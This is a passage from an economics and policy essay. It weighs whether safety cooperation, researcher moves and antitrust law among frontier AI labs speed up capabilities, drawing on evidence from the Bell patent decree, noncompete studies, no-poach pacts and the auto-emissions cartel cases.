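It is harder to say which effect would be larger among frontier labs, because Bloom and colleagues' result is an average over the American economy, most of which is less concentrated than frontier AI. They could separate the two effects because many companies use similar technology but sell in different markets, or the reverse. Frontier labs use similar technology and sell in the same markets, so when OpenAI increases its research, Anthropic both learns something and loses customers.

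### The Bell Labs patents

Firms that choose to share research in a consortium may be unusual. The Bell System's patents are useful evidence because Bell had to open them. Bell ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1956 it settled an antitrust suit with a decree that required it to license all its existing patents for free and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Licensees had previously paid Bell between 1 and 6 percent of the net sales price.

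In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted how often later patents cited Bell's to see whether others then built on its inventions. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that matched them in year, technology class and number of early citations. The two groups received citations at the same rate until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17 percent more than the 0.115 expected from the control group.

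Newcomers were responsible for most of the increase. Young, small companies and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32 percent more, while all other companies cited them only 6 percent more. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT did not cite them any more than before. These four already had agreements that gave them access to Bell's patents, so the decree did not change their access. Their citations are the closest thing in this literature to a direct test of the β₁ − β₀ term, and they match its prediction.

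Whether frontier labs resemble these four companies or the newcomers depends on how much they already know of each other's work. A start-up with few contacts at the leading labs is closer to the newcomers. So when Anthropic publishes a safety method for anyone to adopt, this probably helps the companies that trail Anthropic more than a private exchange with OpenAI would, provided they have the staff and chips to use the method.

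Follow-on invention did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry at issue in the lawsuit. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* explains that Bell's operating companies refused to connect telephones that Bell's own manufacturer had not made. Rivals could use the patents freely but had almost nobody to sell to. In the final version of their paper, published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

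Frontier labs do not control their customers in this way, since a business that buys from OpenAI can usually switch to Anthropic. But knowledge alone is not enough to catch up with these labs either. A company that learns how to make a large model safer still needs the computing power to train one, which few companies can afford.

Bell kept doing research after its patents were opened. It built somewhat less on its own earlier patents, but others' gains outweighed this, and it patented only slightly less overall than the growth of its fields would have predicted. It shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. But Bell was a monopolist with regulated returns, so it had little to gain from cutting research. A frontier lab that had to give away methods its rivals could sell would lose more, and might respond by doing less of that research or hiding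 it better.

The 17 percent figure has other limits as evidence about AI. Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation does not always mean that the inventor used the earlier idea. The decree also barred Bell from competing outside telecommunications, which may have encouraged newcomers in those markets as much as the free patents did. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion, but such figures are an upper bound because they assume that nobody would have made the later inventions without the decree.

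A patent is public once granted, so opening Bell's patents mainly gave companies permission to use what they could already read, along with some technical help from Bell. A lab that reveals an unpublished training method may give its rival new knowledge, so the effect could be larger. Estimates for other patents vary widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite studies that found 50 percent more follow-on invention after courts struck patents down, 10 to 20 percent more when patents stopped applying in biotechnology and chemistry, and no change for patents on genes.

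### Ventures that served collusion

A research venture also gives competitors a reason to meet, and they might use the meetings to hold back output and raise prices. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, looked for signs of this in 785 research ventures that American firms registered between 1985 and 1999 in return for milder antitrust treatment. They compared members with non-members in the same industries.

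Since they could not observe prices or costs, they inferred a venture's effect from its members' market shares. If a venture lowers its members' costs, the members sell more and their share of the market grows. If the members collude, they sell less. Outsiders then expand, but not by enough to make up the difference, so the members' share shrinks, total output falls and customers pay more.

Firms often belonged to several ventures, so Duso and colleagues also calculated the fraction of each firm's direct competitors that it met across all its ventures. They called the top quarter of these networks large and the bottom quarter small. The table gives the estimated change in members' market share over three years and how many standard errors that estimate lies from zero. An estimate usually has to be at least about two standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant.

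| Ventures a firm belonged to | Change in market share (percentage points) | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Any | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| Without direct competitors | +3.4 | 1.7 |
| With direct competitors | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 | 2.1 |

The average venture between competitors had no visible effect, which could mean that savings and collusion cancelled out. Members of large networks lost market share, and Duso and colleagues set the threshold for concern at 18 percent of a firm's direct competitors. In the final version, published in 2014, they again concluded that large networks of direct competitors favour collusion.

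Frontier labs are well past that point. Even if Anthropic had ten direct competitors, meeting OpenAI, Google and Meta in the Frontier Model Forum would give it a network that includes 30 percent of them. There are so few leading companies that almost any useful safety agreement would count as a large network.

A falling market share is only indirect evidence, however. Duso and colleagues found that members of large networks without direct competitors gained market share, which suggests that the losses did not arise simply because large groups are hard to manage. But competitors in a venture may also agree, openly or not, to do less research, as the firms with joint budgets did in the d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model when spillovers were low. Outsiders would then overtake them and win their customers, even if the venture's members had no agreement on prices. The comparison with non-competitors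 cannot rule this out, because firms that do not compete have no reason to restrain each other's research. Duso and colleagues controlled for each firm's research spending, but spending is only a rough measure of what the research achieves.

Duso and colleagues also describe a study by Eric Helland and Michelle Goeree of a 1993 change in US antitrust policy. The government strengthened its leniency programme, which rewards cartel members for reporting the cartel, and this made collusion riskier. Fewer firms joined research ventures afterwards. Helland and Goeree concluded that some firms had been using the ventures to collude, since honest research partners should have had little to fear from the change. But something else around the same time could also have made ventures less attractive.

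The effect of collusion on AI capabilities depends on what the labs agree to do. An agreement to do less research would slow progress, but an agreement on prices might not. In the worked example with high spillovers, a merged company sold less than two competing companies did but made more progress. Labs that raised their prices together would serve fewer customers, and could use the spare chips and extra profit to train the next model.

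Evidence from other industries suggests that collaboration speeds up capabilities when labs pool basic research that each can understand but does not already have, keep competing in research, and reinvest the effort they save.

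## Studies of researchers changing employers

Patents and consortium reports contain what someone has written down. A researcher who changes employers also takes unwritten know-how with her, such as how to tell within the first few hours that a training run is going wrong. She knows which approaches her old lab tried and dropped, and whom to ask when she is stuck.

Knowing what failed can save a lab a lot of time. Suppose a lab has spent two weeks on each of ten ways to stop a model from cheating on its tests, and seven did not work. A rival that hires one of the researchers can skip those seven and save 14 weeks, even if she never describes the three that worked.

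When a researcher moves to another lab, her old lab loses her labour, but her former colleagues still have most of her knowledge, so both labs now have it. The move increases the two labs' combined progress if what the new lab learns from her, or its better use of her talents, outweighs the disruption at the old one. Otherwise it only shifts progress from one lab to the other.

The main studies all concern lasting moves, and temporary exchanges work differently. SEMATECH's members lent it engineers who later returned to their companies, so knowledge could flow both ways and no company lost its people permanently. A visiting researcher can list her lab's failures in an afternoon, but skills learned by working side by side take longer to pass on. A researcher on a shared fellowship is usually junior, so she has less to tell when she arrives, and she takes what she learns to whichever lab hires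 her next.

### What the new employer learns

In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. A move was more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm relied less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's own, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. Moves within a country seemed to transfer knowledge about as well as moves abroad.

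This need not conflict with the results from the Japanese consortia, which did better when their members were close in technology, because a newcomer can share her colleagues' background and still know things they don't. An engineer who trains language models at OpenAI and moves to Anthropic would bring expertise that Anthropic mostly has already, and would use it on Anthropic's core product. A safety researcher with a rarer speciality, such as tracing how a model reasons internally, would come closer to meeting the conditions that Song and colleagues identified. She might transfer more knowledge than the engineer, though less of it would be relevant to capabilities.

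Danish records allow a rough estimate of how much one recruit adds to a firm's patenting. Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2008), in *Labor Mobility and Patenting Activity*, matched Danish firms' applications to the European Patent Office with employment registers for 1999 to 2002. They counted everyone with a bachelor's or master's degree in a technical field as a research worker. Among firms that had patented before 1999, one more research worker hired from another patenting firm was associated with 0.0646 more applications a year, or 14 percent of the average.

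The percentage is high because these firms patented so little. The figures imply that the average firm filed about one application every two years, and that one recruit was associated with one extra application every 15 years. A single recruit is unlikely to speed up a lab with thousands of employees by 14 percent. *The Effect of Learning by Hiring on Productivity*, which also uses Danish data, found that recruiting people who carried knowledge from other firms raised a firm's value added by only 1 to 2 percent.

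### What the old employer loses

Using data up to 2004, Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2011) found in *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* that a firm's innovative activity rose when a researcher left it for another innovative firm. They presumed that people who leave stay in touch with their former colleagues, and that what the old employer learns from them outweighs the disruption and lost knowledge. A later version, *Does the mobility of R&D labor increase innovation?* (2014), again found that moves increased the total patenting of the old and new employers.

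Oettl and Agrawal (2008) found a similar return flow for inventors who moved abroad. The firm that lost an inventor received more knowledge from the inventor's new firm and country. This flow was only twice as strong when the inventor stayed within the same multinational company, so a good deal of knowledge crosses company boundaries through personal contacts.

*Labor Mobility and Patenting Propensity* (2015), a post on a patent law blog, praises the Danish data because studies that find movers through their patents miss anyone who stops patenting after a move. But it reasonably objects that growth in research might cause the moves. In a booming field, firms hire more people from each other and also patent more, even if the newcomers teach them nothing. The post also calls it odd that the old employer's gain depended on how much the new firm patented and not on what the individual did there.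 Kaiser and colleagues had controlled for industry growth and had linked patenting to earlier moves, which the post describes as their best answer.

AI is also booming, so a correlation between hiring and progress would be weak evidence that one causes the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying changes in employment law, as Bloom and colleagues did with tax changes.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

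A noncompete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a competing firm, usually for a fixed period. Michigan made such agreements void in 1905. In March 1985 an antitrust reform repealed the 1905 statute, apparently without anyone noticing that the statute covered noncompetes. One Michigan lawyer later recalled, "We backed our way into it," and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention noncompetes.

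Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, followed 98,468 inventors who, before the repeal, had patented in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. They inferred a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers. After the repeal, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. Mobility levelled off in Michigan while it kept rising in the other states.

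Specialists lost the most freedom to change employers. An inventor one standard deviation more specialised than average was another 12.4 percent less likely to move. Marx and colleagues explain that a C++ programmer can find work in many industries, while most of the firms that want a speech recognition scientist compete with her employer. A researcher who studies deception in large models is in much the same position as the speech scientist. These numbers come from a draft, but the version published in 2009 reached the same conclusions about mobility and specialists.

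Michigan provides less evidence about invention itself. Its patenting did not visibly change after the repeal. It fell behind a weighted average of the other states only from 1995, partly because that average gave a large weight to California, where patenting was surging. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, also found that the repeal drove inventors to states that did not enforce noncompetes, especially those who were more collaborative and those whose work had more impact. These moves shifted invention from Michigan to other states.

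### Whether total invention falls

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) examined whether such losses cancel out across the country. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, they scored how easily firms could enforce noncompetes in every state from 1991 to 2014. Most of the changes in enforceability came from court decisions. The table shows what followed an average-sized change towards stricter enforcement. Weighting patents by citations gives more importance to those that later inventors built on.

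| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Citation-weighted patents in the state | −16 to −18% |
| Inventors changing employers | −3.5% |
| New business openings in innovative industries | −3.1% |
| Jobs created by those openings | −7.0% |
| Research spending relative to assets, listed companies | +10.4% |
| Citation-weighted patents, listed companies | −31.8% |

Listed companies spent more on research, presumably because it had become harder for their staff to take the results to a rival, but they produced fewer patents. Free movement seems to weaken the incentive to do research while making research more productive, and the second effect was larger.

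A company that can keep its staff might patent less and rely more on secrecy. Johnson and colleagues tested this in medicines and medical devices, where firms patent almost everything because rivals can easily copy their products. Patenting fell there too, although the estimate is less certain. Listed companies also hardly changed how often they reported having valuable trade secrets.

Tighter enforcement reduced invention overall rather than just moving it to other states. Nationwide patenting fell in technologies that had been concentrated in states that later tightened enforcement. It would not have fallen if their inventors had just gone elsewhere. The estimates imply that an average tightening in every state would cut patenting in a typical technology by 23 percent, compared with 18 percent in a state that tightens alone. Losses in one state seem to spread because inventors in other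 states have fewer new ideas to build on.

*Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) separately estimated a 13 percent fall in patenting. It found the effect mainly in established firms, whereas Johnson and colleagues found it to be about twice as large for start-ups as for other companies.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall in patenting comes from researchers changing employers less often. Across 19 technology classes, patenting fell most where mobility fell most, with a slope of 0.92. At that slope, a 3.5 percent drop in moves would account for only about 3 points of the 16 to 18 percent fall. Some of the remainder may come from fewer start-ups and from inventors trying less hard when they cannot take an idea elsewhere. Patents that cited another American company fell more than other patents, as one would expect if less knowledge was passing between firms,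 but over the full ten years the difference could be due to chance.

California has long refused to enforce noncompetes, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. Their researchers can already move freely between the two labs, so the share of knowledge that passes between them without any safety agreement (β₀) is probably high. Google DeepMind has many of its researchers in London, where courts can enforce a reasonable noncompete, so its knowledge may spread more slowly through job changes.

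The effect on patents also grew over at least ten years. AI researchers can apply what they know much sooner. A new recruit can warn her team about a bad training setting in her first week, even if she takes longer to become fully useful.

### The Silicon Valley no-poaching pacts

Where noncompetes are void, companies can still hold on to staff by agreeing not to recruit from each other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) describes five such agreements, which senior executives at six technology companies made between 2005 and 2007. Apple made one each with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google made one each with Intel and Intuit. The agreements banned "cold calling", which meant approaching the other company's employees when they had not applied for a job. The Google–Intuit agreement bound only Google.

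The companies enforced the agreements. Apple put Google on an internal "Do Not Call List", and when Apple suspected a breach, Google investigated and reported back. The companies did not tell the affected employees.

The Department of Justice sued in September 2010 and settled with all six companies at once, on terms that barred them from making such agreements for five years. It called the pacts per se unlawful, which means that a court condemns them without considering how much harm they did or the business reasons for them. The companies had worked together on real projects, but the department said that this did not justify the pacts, because they covered all employees, including people with no part in the joint work, and had no end date.

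The employees also sued, and in *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, Judge Lucy Koh (2015) approved a $415 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel after rejecting an earlier one of $324.5 million. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar had already paid $20 million. The class had 64,466 members, who would receive an average of about $5,770 each from the $415 million settlement. Altogether the companies paid about 14 percent of the damages the employees claimed. The case ended before Koh had decided whether to apply the per se rule.

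Frontier labs might want a similar pact for their safety staff. Two labs might talk more openly in a joint project if neither feared losing its team to the other, and losing three people might end a small safety team. But a good motive would not protect a general pact. In January 2025 the federal antitrust agencies warned that no-poach agreements can lead to criminal charges, according to McCarter & English's *Antitrust Guidelines for Worker-Related Business Practices* (2025).

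The 2010 settlement still allowed narrower promises not to recruit. A restriction on recruiting can be lawful if a legitimate collaboration reasonably needs it. Courts then apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. For written contracts, the settlement required the companies to name the collaboration, cover only employees they expected to be directly involved, identify those employees, set an end date and sign the agreement. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to recruit the ten named engineers on a shared test until the test was finished, that would resemble what the settlement allowed, but a promise never to approach anyone on each other's safety teams would resemble the pact between Apple and Google.

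Judging by the noncompete studies, a general pact would probably slow the spread of knowledge about capabilities. It would also make it harder for safety researchers to pressure their employer by threatening to leave for a rival.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to give safety more weight. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. Other founders had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, or work out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data.

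The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic cared about safety, but much of what they knew was how to train a frontier model. OpenAI kept its code, its computers and most of its staff, so two companies then had this knowledge. Within five years, Anthropic was ahead of the other frontier labs. This happened without any agreement between the companies, and a ban on sharing safety research would not have prevented it.

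Whether Anthropic's founding sped up the frontier is less clear. Losing some of its best researchers may have slowed OpenAI down, but competing with a strong new lab may then have sped it up. In Gan's model, a third racing lab speeds up the race, but without Anthropic another company might have taken third place, and the founders would still have done research somewhere. There is much better evidence for faster catching up, because Anthropic matched an established company within a few years once it could pay for the chips.

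### Moves between the labs since then

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. The ratio for Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. These figures do not separate safety researchers from other engineers. They also partly reflect Anthropic's growth, since a company that is hiring quickly will take more people from its rivals than it loses to them.

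Two well-known moves show how much safety recruits' backgrounds can vary. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue that work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. But he had also developed some of the most widely used methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and had led the training that turned OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. Six months after joining Anthropic, he left for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. His expertise could help any of these employers build more capable models, regardless of the job he was hired to do.

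Trade-secret law restrains only part of what researchers can take to a new employer. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain confidential code and business information, which OpenAI denied. A court can order a researcher to return files, but it can hardly make her forget that an approach failed. Marx and colleagues note that violations of confidentiality agreements are difficult to detect or prove, which is one reason firms use noncompetes. In some states a court can also keep a worker from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets, but California's courts have rejected that doctrine.

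None of the labs' public agreements provides for a formal exchange of safety staff. The closest arrangement is a shared training programme such as MATS, in which researchers from several labs mentor junior safety researchers who later take jobs across the field. If a rival later hired one of Amodei's embedded evaluators, she would also bring useful knowledge.

Nobody has estimated how much a safety researcher's move changes how fast her new employer progresses. The patent studies average over thousands of ordinary inventors, while the labs are few, keep their best methods secret and change many things at once. London might offer a comparison like Michigan's. If noncompetes delay some departing Google DeepMind researchers from starting new jobs for months, while colleagues in California start at once, one could check whether the teams waiting for the London researchers progress more slowly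 in the meantime. There would be few such researchers, and the labs would have to disclose who worked on what.

Hiring a rival's safety staff is most likely to speed up capabilities when the recruits also know how to train frontier models and their new employer lacks that knowledge but has the compute to use it.

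## What antitrust cases show

The Justice Department used antitrust law against the Silicon Valley no-poaching pacts because they restrained competition for staff. The same law covers agreements about technology. In two cases, one American and one European, car makers cooperated on cleaner exhausts, and the authorities complained that the cooperation had held the technology back.

### The smog case

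By the 1950s exhaust fumes were causing severe smog in Los Angeles. The American car makers agreed to work on the problem together, and a 1955 cross-licensing agreement let each use the others' pollution-control patents royalty-free. The federal government encouraged this kind of joint work, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

In terms of the spillover models, the car makers raised β to nearly 1 for patented inventions but kept separate research budgets, which encourages free-riding. A company that paid to develop a better device would have had to let every rival use it, and could expect to use its rivals' devices for free.

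In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had been "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since as early as 1953. The opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969) describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents from others.

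The government's allegations included two specific delays. It claimed that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit a device for recycling crankcase fumes to cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it to the 1962 models. It also claimed that in early 1964 they agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. Later that year the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the car makers then fitted controls to their 1966 models. If the allegations were true, each agreement aimed at a delay of about a year, and competition from outside suppliers prevented the second delay.

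The car makers settled after eight months of negotiation. They admitted nothing, paid no fine and did not have to do any extra research. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the consent decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The government therefore sought to remedy slow progress by limiting cooperation between the companies.

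No court decided whether the car makers had delayed anything. Others sued them over the same conduct, but the plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay.

### The European decision on diesel cars

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken EU competition law. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which a car can remove by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue removes more of the oxides but empties the AdBlue tank sooner, so a cleaner car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

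From 2009 to 2014 the companies held regular technical meetings about this system. The Commission found that they agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should cover between refills and the average AdBlue consumption they would assume. Each company therefore knew that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology.

The companies acknowledged their part in the cartel and settled. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing.

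The Commission accepted some of the cooperation. It told the companies that they could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. These projects left each company free to build a cleaner car than its rivals. By the same reasoning, AI labs could agree on a common format for safety tests or on a minimum safety standard, but they could not agree to cap how safe their systems are.

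### What the car cases predict about capabilities

In both cases the cooperation allegedly slowed pollution control, while the companies kept improving their cars in other ways. Cleaner exhaust costs the car maker money and mostly benefits people other than the buyer, so a company has little reason to provide it unless a rival or a regulator forces it to. A rival that does better also shows the regulator what it could demand from everyone, and the companies avoid that risk by agreeing to hold back.

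Some AI safety work is similar. Preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon mainly protects people who aren't the lab's customers, and a model that refuses too much annoys customers. If labs decided together how much of this work to do, they might agree to do little. If the labs in Gan's model agreed to halve their safety share, from 5 to 2.5 percent of compute, and moved the difference into capability research, that research would have 5 percent more compute and go about 2.5 percent faster. An agreement like those in the car cases would therefore greatly reduce safety research but speed up capabilities only slightly.

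The car cases are a poor guide to safety work that customers want. A lab whose coding agent never deletes the wrong file can win business from its rivals, so it has a reason to improve the agent whatever the others do. Customers want many of the safety methods that have a large capability externality. Car makers might also have behaved differently if they had been unable to sell cars without better exhausts. If unsolved safety problems are keeping AI models off the market, an agreement that slows safety research would slow capabilities too.

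Antitrust cases are also a skewed sample of cooperation, because authorities sue when they suspect that companies have restricted competition. A venture that sped up its members' technical progress would give them no such reason to sue, so even if most safety ventures sped up capabilities, few would end up in court.

### The rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so courts read the law as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, and judge most others under the rule of reason.

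In a rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or keeping a product off the market. The defendants can then respond by showing that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

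OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's models would probably survive the first step, because each company still decided what to release, when and at what price. A joint promise to hold back new models would be much harder to defend. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court might see such a promise as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it per se.

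Felstead quotes a 1984 Supreme Court decision on televised college football, which said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output as illegal per se. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some restraints. AI labs would struggle to use the same argument, since each can build models without the others.

### Safety as a defence

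Even under the rule of reason, labs might not be able to defend a pause on safety grounds. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy.

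The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not accept the defence that competition was unreasonable in a particular trade, even though the Court did not dispute that bad engineering kills people. A defendant has to show that its agreement promotes competition. Labs could therefore argue that pooling their tests produces better models for customers. But Amodei's main argument for pacing, that competitive pressure makes labs go dangerously fast, resembles the one the engineers lost with.

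Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that a failed safety test triggers and outsiders monitor, because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. But a lab's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled. If they wrongly advise that the pause is legal, the lab could face years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and suits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

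### The joint research statutes

Congress reduced these risks for joint research by passing the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, in response to the complaint that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. In 1993 it extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. According to a comment by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, the act's main effects are that courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason, and that members that properly notify the government of a venture face limited damages.

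Suppose a court finds that a venture cost its customers $1 billion. The members would normally owe $3 billion, but if they had notified the government, they would owe only the $1 billion in actual damages. The Act can also let them recover their legal fees from a plaintiff who sues without good grounds.

AI safety projects could qualify for the Act's protection. Its definition of a joint venture includes theoretical analysis, experiments, testing of prototypes and the exchange of research information (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). But the definition expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes promises to stay out of other research, unless a venture reasonably needs them to protect its members' secrets. Two labs could therefore get the Act's protection for developing a training method together, but not for agreeing to stop training.

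These boundaries resemble a distinction in the economic models. In the worked example, labs that shared all their results and funded research jointly made the most progress, with a cost reduction of 8.00. Labs that only set their budgets together made the least progress when spillovers were low, with a reduction of 1.90. The Act was written to encourage ventures of the first kind. It would not protect an agreement that only held down each lab's own research.

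Under the Act, members of a collaboration must have a written agreement and notify the government within 90 days of signing it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers had helped develop a bill on the subject, argues that formal contracts often don't fit AI security work, because a researcher who discovers a flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company that day. The labs can therefore protect a long, formal research project, which could pass on a good deal of knowledge about training, more easily than a quick warning, which passes on very little.

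### The withdrawn guidelines

From 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally sue. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts had the means and incentive to do similar work. A project between OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified, because Google, Meta and xAI would have remained outside it, but a project that included every frontier lab would not have.

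The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect developments in the law. Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several commenters asked them to cover AI safety. By August 2026 the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, according to Just Security, and antitrust experts were still asking for some in November.

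Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a particular plan. Either often takes months. If takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's baseline, a six-month wait would use up a third of that time.

### Whether the law favours acceleration

Judges and officials treat faster innovation as a benefit of collaboration and an agreed delay as a harm. This suggests that a safety project that also speeds up capabilities is easier to defend than an agreement to slow them down. If labs do what their lawyers approve, antitrust law could unintentionally favor safety collaboration that speeds up capabilities. The table compares how American law treats several arrangements.

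| Arrangement | Likely effect on capabilities | Treatment under antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research with notice to the government | Faster, if the methods also improve capabilities | Rule of reason, actual damages only |
| Informal exchange of warnings or test results | Small | Usually rule of reason, triple damages |
| Agreement to pause | Slower | Possibly illegal per se, triple damages |
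| One lab pauses by its own decision | Slower for that lab | Lawful, since there is no agreement |
| Congress orders a pause | Slower | Lawful, since labs are obeying a statute |

Officials also treat speed as a sign that a market is working. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Ferguson cited the labs' almost weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition. By that measure, an agreement that reduced releases to one every three months would appear to harm competition, however much testing the labs did between releases.

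One promise in OpenAI's charter combines both kinds of cooperation. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The assistance would speed the other project up, while the end of competition might let it go more slowly. Felstead thinks the promise could become an illegal restriction of output once OpenAI and the other company agreed on terms. If OpenAI assisted the project but kept competing with it, the main legal objection would disappear, but the pressure to race would remain.

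The terms that make a pause more likely to hold also make it harder to defend legally. Alaga and Schuett, whose scheme Felstead analyses, proposed that labs stop work on a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous capability in it. If each lab decides for itself, the legal risk is small, but none can be sure that the others will stop. If the labs sign a contract, tell each other about failed tests and penalise any lab that carries on, the pause is more likely to hold, but the same documents would prove an agreement between competitors. Felstead considers it more defensible for each lab to have a separate contract with a common auditor, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

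However, the law does not protect every collaboration that might speed up research. The smog suit was about joint research, and the old guidelines offered no safety zone to a venture that included the whole industry. If labs shared methods but also divided the research among themselves, their agreement could count as a restraint of trade, even if it produced results faster.

The labs have not behaved as the argument predicts either. They could have set up a joint training project under the 1993 Act at any time, but none of their public arrangements comes close to one. They mostly exchange warnings, which have weaker legal protection. Commercial rivalry explains this better than antitrust law does, since a lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

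Rivalry could also explain why the labs have not paused. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. None did, although each could lawfully have stopped on its own. Felstead attributes this to the labs' doubts about whether the others would follow. An agreement could have removed those doubts, so antitrust law may have helped prevent a pause, but nobody knows whether the labs would have signed an agreement if it had been legal.

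Uncertainty about the law also discourages some exchanges of knowledge. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to publicly released ones because testing unreleased models would have attracted regulators' attention. Evaluators learn more about a rival's plans from an unreleased model, so this caution may have reduced the spread of knowledge about capabilities.

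Antitrust fears can keep labs from working together against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped shorten this lead to 4 to 6 months. American labs could detect more distillation by comparing suspicious accounts and patterns of use. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members of the Frontier Model Forum "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. If those concerns are the real obstacle, antitrust law is helping trailing labs catch up by preventing a form of safety collaboration.

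### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove some of this uncertainty. Bob Latta and George Whitesides led the effort in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk, or when they agree to delay or limit AI to reduce such a risk.

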